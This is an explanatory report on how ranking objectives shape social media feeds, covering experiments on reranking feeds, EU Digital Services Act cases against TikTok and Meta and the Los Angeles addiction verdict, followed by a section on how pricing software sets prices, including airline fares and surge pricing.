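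In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower change on 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign. Their browser extension used a language model to find political posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to opponents. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' for one week. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, stressed in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* that the team removed no posts.

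William Brady and colleagues gave each of 2,000 users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). One feed ranked posts by engagement and another showed them in chronological order. The third, called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters, and more to posts likely to start constructive discussion.

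The largest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), lasted six months and covered 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X. It compared the platforms' usual feeds with five alternatives. Two ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. Two replaced political posts, either with posts that defied party stereotypes or with posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. The last added news from a politically mixed list of 95 outlets.

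The table separates the effects on satisfaction, attitudes and use. "SD" means standard deviations, and "degrees" are points on a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a political party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Change to the feed | Satisfaction and wellbeing | Political attitudes | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | No significant change in wellbeing | 0.12 SD more conservative on policy and news; no change in polarisation | Engagement up 0.14 SD |
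| Hostile posts moved down (Piccardi and colleagues) | Less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not afterwards | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | No significant change |
| Diversified feed instead of engagement ranking (Northwestern University) | More enjoyment after the election | More accurate sense of what others consider acceptable | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |
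| Five alternatives, averaged (Stray and colleagues) | Slightly worse experiences (0.038 SD); no change in wellbeing | Gap between ratings of the two parties down 1.5 degrees | Daily time down 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, up 19 on X |

#### Satisfaction

People enjoyed Bluesky more with the diversified feed, whereas the five alternatives that Stray and colleagues tested made reported experiences slightly worse on average. The results probably differ because of what replaced the original posts. Adding news and adding posts that defied stereotypes accounted for most of the decline, lowering reported experience by 0.068 and 0.064 standard deviations respectively. Both changes introduced posts from accounts that users didn't follow. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones caused no significant decline, which is closer to the Bluesky result.

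Engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content on Bluesky by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Users with the engagement-ranked feed saw their networks as more hostile to the other party, and Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* reports that they overestimated partisan animosity. They posted, liked and shared about as much as other users, so a platform that monitored only those actions would not have detected these effects.

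#### Attitudes

Switching between ranked and chronological feeds did not affect polarisation in either the 2020 study or the one by Gauthier and colleagues, but both experiments that targeted particular posts on Facebook, Reddit or X reduced it. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel each other out. The intervention by Piccardi and colleagues was more concentrated. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their paper, reports a 91% drop in exposure to hostile posts.

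The warming of 2.1 degrees has a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost double the estimate. Adding hostile posts cooled feelings by a similar amount, 2.5 degrees, which makes a chance result less likely. The researchers equate each shift with three years or more of change in American attitudes. Such comparisons sound impressive partly because attitudes change so slowly. Polarisation has risen by only about 0.6 degrees a year, according to the estimate that Stray and colleagues use.

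All five alternative feeds were estimated to reduce polarisation, but only two had significant effects on their own: the one that demoted toxic posts and the one that added news. Participants felt warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own, so greater goodwill explains only part of the reduction.

Researchers also disagree about the political direction of X's ranking. Gauthier and colleagues found that it favoured conservative posts and showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, also found less news in the ranked feed, but thought ranking might make the remaining news more moderate. Both could be right, because Gauthier and colleagues counted all posts, including those from political activists, whom the ranking promoted.

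#### Time and engagement

If a platform already ranked posts for the longest possible visits, any other ranking would shorten them. Facebook fits this pattern, but X does not. This is probably because platforms rank by a weighted mix of actions, and the order that attracts the most likes and replies may not keep people on the platform longest. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could probably improve their social effects without reducing the time users spend on them. However, the changes in time spent that they measured were only seconds a day, and the browser extension could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

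Accounts of the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues conflict on whether less hostile feeds reduced engagement. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. The 2024 version of the paper reports no statistically significant difference and says that any effect would therefore be small. That inference is doubtful. People with the altered feed liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. With 727 people, that comparison was too small to rule out a real fall of about 16%, which would matter a great deal to a platform.

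Demoting hostile posts also need not reduce engagement. In the same data, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones.

### How ranking changes the behaviour it learns from

All these experiments compare feeds as if users had fixed preferences. A recommender also influences the behaviour it later learns from. It can record responses only to posts it has shown, so its training data partly reflect its earlier selections.

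Suppose a user likes football and cooking equally, and a system shows each topic in proportion to its share of the user's past clicks. By chance, seven of the first ten clicks are on football, so the system now shows football 70% of the time. The user is equally likely to click on either topic when it appears, so about 70% of the next hundred clicks will also be on football. The data appear to confirm a preference that the user doesn't have. If the system always put the leading topic first, cooking could disappear altogether.

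Ranking can also change users, or at least which accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues provide the clearest evidence from a real platform. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account at the end of the experiment, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The chronological feeds of those who had moved contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts. The 60% figure comes from a small group who ran a browser extension, and it is imprecise. The estimated difference was 9.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 2.6 to 15.5.

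People who had switched to the chronological feed, by contrast, kept following the accounts they had found earlier. This may explain why turning ranking off had no comparable effect on attitudes, and why the 2020 study of Facebook and Instagram found no effect, since a few months without ranking would not undo years of choices made with it. But the researchers could not rule out that people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed respond differently from those who kept the default.

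The same process complicates the audit by Milli and colleagues. They used a chronological feed to represent users' own choices, but Twitter's ranking had helped users find some of the accounts in that feed.

Publishers and other creators also respond to ranking, as BuzzFeed's complaint to Facebook illustrated, but experiments on a few thousand users don't capture this. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, because creators would learn to post more constructively. Creators might also learn to imitate whatever the classifier labels as compassion.

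Simulations can represent such effects, but their results depend on assumptions about how people react. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would reduce retweets by 1.5 per user on average but increase engagement in about a third of the months studied. *A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence* (2026) is a registered trial designed to test whether early ranking decisions have lasting effects in a live news feed on the feed-building service Graze.

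### Alternatives to engagement

#### Surveys

A survey records what people say about a post or their recent experience when they have a moment to consider it. Collecting enough answers costs money, and surveys interrupt people, who tire of repeated questions.

Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ranked by survey answers, selecting the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-ranked feed. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same.

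Maximising stated satisfaction could therefore mean showing people more of what they already agree with. When tweets had equal ratings, the researchers ranked the less hostile ones higher, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. Their pool of tweets was tiny, though, and half of it came from the engagement ranking. A platform with millions of posts might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

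#### Predicted satisfaction

A platform can't ask every user about every post, but it can train a model on the answers it has and predict the rest. It can then add these predictions to its ranking formula alongside predicted likes and replies. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of data beyond ordinary engagement could help a platform learn which content users consume on impulse and which they value.

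This makes survey data usable at scale, but the platform has to keep collecting new answers. Suppose people who call an article worthwhile have usually spent two minutes reading it. The model will learn to favour long reading times, which gives publishers a reason to pad their articles. Predicted satisfaction then rises while actual satisfaction falls, until new surveys reveal the change. Even without manipulation, the highest predictions will tend to be too high, as with any noisy proxy, and sparse survey data make the errors larger.

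#### Long-term holdout tests

In a holdout test, a platform keeps a random group of users on an old or simpler feed for months or years while everyone else receives the changes. Twitter kept nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed in this way. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compared their feeds with ranked ones and found that ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied.

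A long test can reveal slow effects, such as people gradually giving up a platform they used heavily at first. But the results take longer to arrive, and users in the holdout group miss out on any real improvements in the meantime. Ranking still affects these users indirectly, because the people they follow write for an audience that sees ranked feeds.

A holdout is also only as informative as the outcome the platform measures. In the Kleinberg model, whether people keep coming back (retention) is a better guide than session length, because the considered self decides whether to visit. But retention shows only that a visit is worth more than nothing. In the earlier example, the user would keep returning to either feed, although one has a net benefit of 7 and the other a net benefit of 1.

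#### Weights set by users

Users could also choose the weights themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on 19 human values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, such as caring, achievement and tradition. A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system adds up the weighted scores, much as X does with predicted actions.

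In the first of two experiments, 141 people saw pairs of feeds built from their own X posts and tried to identify the one ranked by a value they held strongly. They succeeded in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Success varied from 100% for protecting nature to 47% for avoiding upsetting others. In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set how much each value counted in the ranking. They could still recognise their feeds, though less easily when they combined several values.

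The new order had almost nothing in common with X's. The average similarity was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This means that any two posts appeared in the same order in both feeds only about 53% of the time, if ties are ignored. But the posts all came from a pool selected by X's ranking, so users were rearranging material that X already expected to engage them.

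These experiments show that people can recognise a feed ranked by their values, but not whether they would prefer it after a month. The system also requires more of users, who have to understand and adjust up to 19 sliders, and of the platform, which has to run a language model on every post. Someone who turns up "caring" and "equality" may be describing the person they would like to be and find the resulting feed dull. Because the system measures only how strongly a post expresses a value, a fraudster's charity appeal could score as highly for caring as a genuine one.

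## Who answers for harm done by a feed?

When a feed harms someone, the law holds the company that runs it responsible, rather than the employees who chose its weights. In the EU, regulators can fine a very large platform for failing to assess or reduce the risks of its recommender system. In the US, a Los Angeles jury in March 2026 ordered Meta and YouTube to pay $6 million over harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Neither approach has been fully tested, because Meta has appealed and the European Commission's findings against TikTok and Meta were still preliminary in November 2026.

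### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, and its legislation database, EUR-Lex (2022), lists the act as in force. The text published by the Council of the European Union places some duties on all but the smallest online platforms and adds stricter ones for very large platforms, which the Commission designates by their number of users in the EU.

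**Disclosure (Article 27).** A platform's terms and conditions must explain the main parameters of its recommender system in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The law firm Freshfields notes that platforms do not have to disclose every parameter. A platform could probably comply by explaining that predicted replies count for more than predicted likes. X went further in August and published its exact weights.

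**A feed without profiling (Article 38).** A very large platform must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests, behaviour or other characteristics. A list of the most-watched videos that is the same for everyone would qualify. The platform doesn't have to make this version the default.

Article 34 requires a very large platform to assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. These risks include the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights or elections, and serious harm to physical and mental wellbeing. The company must consider how the design of its recommender affects each risk, and keep the assessment's supporting documents for at least three years.

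Article 35 then requires the company to mitigate the risks it has identified through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which may include testing and changing the recommender. The act does not prescribe an objective function, so a platform may rank by engagement if its safeguards deal adequately with the consequences.

Article 37 requires independent auditors to check compliance every year at the platform's expense. Their fee cannot depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. If their opinion is not fully positive, the platform has one month to say how it will carry out their recommendations or to justify refusing.

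**Complaints (Article 20).** People can complain free of charge if a platform removes their post or restricts its visibility because it considers the post illegal or against its rules. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and software cannot make it alone. This right covers moderation but not ordinary ranking. An author could challenge a decision to restrict a post as spam, but not a low ranking based on few predicted replies. A viewer could not use this right to object to a feed full of lawful dieting videos. Any user can complain to a national regulator about a suspected breach of the act, and data protection law gives people separate rights over some automated decisions.

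Article 41 also assigns responsibility inside the company. A very large platform must have a head of compliance who reports directly to its management body and cannot be removed without that body's approval. The management body must review the company's approach to these risks at least once a year.

The Commission can open proceedings when it suspects a breach. Before ruling against a company, it must send the company preliminary findings that explain the changes it is considering. The company can examine the evidence and reply, or offer commitments that the Commission may make binding. If the Commission confirms the breach, it must order the company to comply, and it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if the breach was intentional or negligent.

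### TikTok's "addictive design"

In February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings on four features that encourage people to stay on TikTok: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) alleges that constantly "rewarding" users with new videos puts them on autopilot and may lead to compulsive use. The Commission accused TikTok of disregarding warning signs, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and said its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents.

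This allegation resembles the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan in which impulse keeps people scrolling after they have lost interest. In the model, however, opening the app is a considered choice and therefore evidence that the user expects to benefit, whereas the Commission treats frequent opening as a possible sign of compulsion. The Commission's interpretation is more plausible where notifications prompt the visits.

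The Commission wants TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. TikTok told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that it would challenge them by every available means (*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesman said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on TikTok. This figure is evidence of heavy use, but it doesn't establish how much of that use the app's design caused or how many of those children the design harmed.

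### Facebook and Instagram

In July, the European Commission made similar allegations against Meta about the same four kinds of feature. It accused Meta of inadequately assessing their effects on users' wellbeing (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real screen-time breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". It is unclear what the last demand would require. Halving every weight in the value model would leave the order of posts unchanged, so Meta would have to rank posts partly on something else, such as predicted satisfaction, or limit how much engagement can affect the ranking.

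Meta replied that the findings did not accurately reflect the significant steps it had taken to protect teenagers, according to a news report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). In *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, Stanciuc (2026) used Meta's 2025 turnover of roughly $201 billion to calculate a maximum fine of about $12 billion.

Verfassungsblog called the legal basis contestable and suggested that the decision makes more sense as a strategic and symbolic move. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention autoplay or infinite scroll, so the Commission has to rely on general duties to assess and reduce harm to wellbeing. Meta can therefore argue that its existing protections are sufficient. But a law that listed forbidden features would soon be out of date as platforms changed their designs.

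### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The November findings challenge TikTok's use of engagement more directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* alleges that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, even if it concerns sadness, isolation or body image. The full press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), says the system counts repeatedly watching or liking weight-loss videos as a sign of interest. A teenager who watches such videos because they make her anxious would therefore get more of them.

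Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators obtained internal documents and examined about 20,000 videos with advice from mental health professionals and system design specialists. They deliberately studied videos that were legal and followed TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" videos. Officials argued that such videos could appear harmless individually but do damage through repetition. They said they had not needed access to the exact algorithm. They kept their testing methods secret so platforms could not game them, which also makes the evidence hard for outsiders to judge.

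TikTok already tries to reduce repetition with what it calls dispersion, a limit on how many similar videos the feed shows in a row. Users can also refresh the feed or tap "not interested". Martin reported that the Commission considers dispersion ineffective and found that refreshing helped only briefly and that "not interested" stopped working after a while.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's own risk assessment for 2025. In that assessment, TikTok acknowledged that repeated exposure to lawful material could harm wellbeing. It gave several kinds of online engagement a single combined risk rating, which was medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. To support the lower rating, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges.

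Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos TikTok allows, so the number of removals cannot show whether it works. If 40 of a user's next 100 videos were about dieting and all 40 followed the rules, TikTok would have nothing to remove, and the repetition would not appear in its evidence. TikTok would need to measure how often users receive such runs and how long the runs last.

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want, rather than on signals such as viewing time. This would help people who linger on videos they would rather avoid. It might do little for someone who asks for extreme dieting videos. An effective limit on repetition would probably protect that person more. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

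TikTok may also have useful evidence. Martin described an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had excluded about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His inclusion does not establish that the changes would have saved him. A control group can show whether a safeguard works, but withholding one from children is difficult to defend when the possible harm is so serious. Under Article 40, the Commission can require a very large platform to explain how it tests its recommender.

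The case has already influenced proposed legislation. In September, the Commission introduced a KIDS Act that would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. The rule's effect will depend largely on how the final law treats the word "solely", because a platform could add survey answers to its formula with a weight too small to change many feeds.

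### The Los Angeles verdict

A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable on 25 March 2026 for designing addictive products that harmed a young user. The total award against both companies was $6 million, according to Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026).

Her case rested on a design-defect theory, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a heater that tips over too easily even if the factory built it exactly as planned. Her lawyers applied similar reasoning to features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications. They did not sue over particular posts. This mattered because Section 230, a US law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The judge allowed the claims to proceed because they concerned "product design and other non-speech issues".

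One day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for enabling child exploitation on its platforms. The court in that case had taken a similar view of Section 230.

A Los Angeles judge has since refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A jury's verdict does not bind other courts, so the appeal could influence later cases more than the trial did.

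#### Can a court separate design from content?

In the Techdirt article, Mike Masnick imagines an Instagram with all its usual features in which every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted, so the harm must come from the content. He quotes Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design and content "illusory", because a social network consists of other people's posts and its design determines how it presents them.

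The paint example shows that the content matters, but not that the design makes no difference. A dieting video might be harmless on its own but harmful as the fortieth in a row, and the platform controls how many the user sees. This reply is strongest for autoplay and notifications, which work much the same way whatever the video shows. It is weaker for recommendations, since a complaint about too many dieting videos is partly a complaint about their subject. An appeal court could reasonably treat recommendations differently from autoplay and notifications.

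#### Would liability restrict speech?

Masnick also fears for free speech and smaller websites. Search engines rank results, email providers filter spam, and even a forum that puts the newest post first has chosen how to present posts. If any such choice could lead to a trial, a small site might stop hosting users' posts. A larger one might suppress whole subjects, such as eating disorders, including posts by people recovering from them.

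Commission officials answered a similar concern by stressing that the TikTok case was not about removing content. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to consider how their safeguards affect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. A damages award comes with no comparable guidance, so a company must work out for itself which changes would protect it from the next lawsuit. The speech objection is therefore stronger against the American approach, although a platform facing a large European fine might also remove more than it needs to.

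#### Is "addiction" the right word?

Carolina Are, a social media researcher at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that courts and policymakers were testing whether "addictive" was the right word. People can use an app heavily because they enjoy it, and even compulsive use is not necessarily a medical disorder.

The experiments on live feeds found little or no effect on average wellbeing, but a feed can seriously harm a minority of users without changing the average much. Suppose a design lowers the wellbeing of one user in a hundred by half a standard deviation and affects nobody else. The average falls by only 0.005 standard deviations, which is much too small for those experiments to detect. Their results therefore neither rule out such harm nor provide evidence for it.

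The dispute over terminology matters less under the Digital Services Act, because Article 34 covers foreseeable serious harm to wellbeing with or without a diagnosis. A jury has to decide whether a design harmed a particular person. It can hear about her life in detail, but nobody can observe how she would have fared with a different feed.

### Managing risk and compensating harm

| | Digital Services Act | Los Angeles lawsuit |
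|---|---|---|
| Main issue | Whether the company properly assessed and reduced risks | Whether the design harmed this user |
| Who brings the case | The Commission | The user |
| Proof that a particular person suffered harm | Not required | Essential |
| Possible result | An order to change the service, and a fine | Damages |
| People directly affected | Users across the EU | One user |

The European approach can change a feed before anyone proves an injury, but it depends heavily on the company's own account of its risks. A platform could document its decisions carefully and satisfy its auditors but still harm someone, or breach the act through a poor assessment without harming anybody.

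A lawsuit focuses on the injury itself, but it usually begins years after the design decisions that led to the injury. A single award also gives a large company little financial reason to change. Meta has revenue of $201 billion a year, so it takes in $6 million about every 16 minutes, and about 2,000 awards of that size would equal the maximum European fine. Verdicts like this one therefore put pressure on Meta mainly by encouraging similar claims.

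Article 54 combines the two approaches by giving users the right to seek compensation for damage caused by a platform's breach of the act. If the Commission confirms its findings against TikTok, a user could cite that decision as evidence of a breach. The user would still have to persuade a court that the breach, rather than something else in their life, had caused the damage.

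## How does pricing software choose a price?

Pricing software predicts how many people would buy at each price, then picks the price that scores best on its objective function, usually revenue or profit. The choice between those two objectives changes the price. Revenue and profit are easier to measure than the value of a social media post, so pricing software needs fewer proxies in its objective than a social network does.

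### Demand and the objective

Suppose a shop sells 100 − 2p units a day at a price of p pounds, and each unit costs the shop £10. Then

revenue = p(100 − 2p)

profit = (p − 10)(100 − 2p)

As the price increases, revenue and profit both rise to a peak and then fall. Revenue peaks where its slope, 100 − 4p, is zero, which gives a price of £25. The slope of profit is 120 − 4p, so profit peaks at £30.

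| Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | 60 | £1,200 | £600 | −0.67 |
| £25 | 50 | £1,250 | £750 | −1 |
| £30 | 40 | £1,200 | £800 | −1.5 |
| £35 | 30 | £1,050 | £750 | −2.33 |

A shop that tells its software to maximise revenue gives up £50 a day in profit. This may be worthwhile, since the ten extra customers might come back. If the shop wanted as many customers as possible without making a loss, it would charge £10 and sell 80 units.

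Elasticity is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. Demand is called inelastic when this figure is between 0 and −1. Raising the price then reduces sales so little that revenue goes up, so a seller maximising revenue or profit would gain by raising it further. At the most profitable price, the markup as a share of the price equals 1 divided by the size of the elasticity. In this example, the markup is £20 on a price of £30, or two-thirds, which equals 1/1.5.

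### Learning how buyers respond

Sellers don't know the demand formula, such as 100 − 2p, in advance. They can estimate it from past sales, but the estimate can be wrong. For example, a hotel charges more on busy weekends, so its records may show more bookings at higher prices. Software that treated this correlation as causal would predict that raising prices attracts guests.

A better estimate requires prices that differed for reasons unrelated to demand. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2022), in *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, used hotel managers' delays in applying recommended prices. If software recommends an increase on Monday and the manager makes it on Thursday, rooms sell at the old price for three days under the new conditions. Castillo (2020), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, used the rounding of Uber's fare multipliers. If Uber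 rounded to the nearest tenth, for example, riders with calculated multipliers of 1.24 and 1.26 would pay 1.2 and 1.3 times the normal fare under almost the same conditions.

A seller can also create the differences itself by trying several prices at random. In the shop example, sales of 60 at £20 and 40 at £30 would be enough to recover the whole demand line. Real sales fluctuate from day to day, so the shop would have to repeat the test many times. Each day at £20 would earn it £200 less profit than a day at £30. The shop therefore needs to test enough to get a good estimate without continuing to sell at prices it already knows are worse.

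### Holding back limited stock

An airline can sell a seat cheaply today or hold it for someone who may pay more later. Ken Littlewood, an employee of the British airline BOAC, devised a rule for this choice. Suppose early buyers will pay $130 and late buyers $300. The airline should hold a k-th seat for late buyers if

$300 × P(at least k late buyers) > $130

If every number of late buyers from 0 to 9 is equally likely, the fifth held seat has a 50% chance of selling and is worth $150 on average. The sixth has a 40% chance and is worth $120. The airline should therefore hold five seats and offer the rest at $130. The value of holding a seat works like the £10 unit cost in the shop example, because the airline gives up that value whenever it sells the seat early.

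For *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021) obtained a large US airline's pricing code and its internal data on 300,000 flights. The code extends Littlewood's rule to about a dozen fare classes and sets how many seats to sell at each fare. Customers see the cheapest fare that still has seats. Average prices rose by more than 70% over the 120 days before departure. They rose even on flights that were selling poorly, because early-booking discounts expired.

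The airline used a crude calculation that treated each flight as if no other existed. Bookings on one of its two daily flights on a route did not affect the price of the other, and rivals' fares had no direct effect either. The airline had used this method for more than 25 years, partly because an exact solution for a large network would take far too much computation.

### Surge pricing

A ride-hailing company also has limited capacity, but higher fares can attract more drivers. Surge pricing multiplies the normal fare when too few drivers are near the people requesting rides. Some riders then wait or travel another way, and some drivers move towards the higher fares. In Houston in 2017, Uber's multiplier could change every two minutes and differ between areas about 400 metres across. Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018), in research published by Uber, found that access to a map of surge prices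 explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves.

If fares are too low at a busy time, a shortage of drivers can make itself worse. *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2017) describes a platform that runs out of idle drivers nearby and has to send cars to distant customers. A driver who needs 5 minutes to reach each rider can complete four 10-minute trips in an hour. If the pickup takes 20 minutes, the same driver completes only two, which leaves even fewer cars available.

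#### Who gains from it

In the final version of the Houston study, Castillo (2025) estimated how the market would have worked if fares had not varied with demand. Compared with such fares, surge pricing raised riders' surplus, the value of their trips beyond what they paid, by 3.57% of Uber's gross revenue, or about 71 cents on an average $20 fare. Drivers lost 0.98% of gross revenue (20 cents), and Uber's current profits fell by 0.50% of gross revenue (10 cents). Riders at every income level benefited, while drivers who worked long hours lost the most, especially women.

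According to the 2020 draft, riders gain from surge pricing. They wait less, and scarce cars go to the people most willing to pay for them. Average fares are also lower, because a company with a single fare has to set it high all day to avoid shortages at busy times. Drivers save time too, but they value an hour less than a rider hurrying to the airport does, and the lower average fares reduce their earnings.

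The draft also suggests what Uber was trying to maximise. Riders' demand was inelastic even in the long run, so Uber could have raised its revenue by charging more, but its general level of fares was almost exactly the one that maximised riders' surplus. Castillo attributes this to satisfied riders continuing to use the service, which may matter more to Uber than immediate profit.

These estimates come from a model of one city where Uber had no ride-hailing competitor. They also depend on the fare Uber would charge without surge pricing. Castillo's draft assumed the uniform fare that was best for riders, and a different uniform fare would change how the gains are divided.

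A study of the Chinese cities of Guangzhou and Shenzhen, described in the South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*, suggests that surge pricing benefited part-time drivers, who could pick the best hours, but reduced the earnings of full-time drivers.

In 2023, Uber stopped taking a fixed 25% of each UK fare and began to calculate the rider's price and the driver's pay separately. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers who had requested their data from Uber. Adjusted for inflation, average pay per hour, including waiting time, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Uber's median cut rose to 29%, though its mean cut stayed at 25%, as the company had said.

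The mean cut per trip also understates Uber's share of total fares, because Uber took a larger percentage of more expensive trips. Suppose it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. Its average cut is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 that riders paid, or 34%. The study cannot show that the new pricing caused the fall in hourly pay, because the drivers were volunteers, and the number of drivers and the demand for rides may have changed at the same time.

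### Prices that depend on the buyer

Surge pricing and airline fares are forms of dynamic pricing, in which the price changes with conditions such as the time, the remaining stock or demand. In personalised pricing, the price depends on data about the customer, such as past purchases or browsing. Two people who request the same ride from the same corner at the same moment should get the same dynamic price but could get different personalised prices.

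Dynamic pricing can separate groups of customers. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated that business travellers were on average five times less sensitive to price than leisure travellers. The airline they studied didn't personalise its fares, but it required early booking for the cheapest ones, so many people who planned their trips late couldn't get them.

The effect of personalised pricing on buyers depends on how much the seller knows. The table uses the earlier example of a shop with demand of 100 − 2p, and assumes that the shop can charge two prices if it knows something about the most each customer would pay. Buyers' surplus is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay.

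| What the shop knows | Prices | Units sold | Profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | £30 | 40 | £800 | £400 |
| Whether the buyer would pay £30 | £30 or £20 | 60 | £1,000 | £500 |
| Whether the buyer would pay £40 | £40 or £25 | 50 | £1,050 | £325 |
| Each buyer's exact maximum | That maximum | 80 | £1,600 | £0 |

In the second row, nobody pays more than before, and 20 more people can buy. In the third row, the shop makes more profit, but the 20 keenest customers pay £10 extra. With complete information, the shop takes the entire benefit of every sale.

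This range of outcomes fits the limited evidence. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarises two earlier studies. Dubé and Misra found that personalised pricing raised sellers' profits substantially but had mixed effects on consumers, and Shiller found that browsing history alone was highly effective for estimating the most a person would pay. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) studies a Prague taxi platform where riders choose between cars with different prices and waiting times, so a rider's past choices show roughly how much that person will pay to save a few minutes.

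#### The Instacart test

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes a test of whether online grocery prices differed between shoppers. The think tank ran it with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the media group More Perfect Union. Participants filled identical baskets at the same time on Instacart, an American delivery service. The test covered five shops in September 2025, and 193 of the 437 participants supplied records complete enough to analyse.

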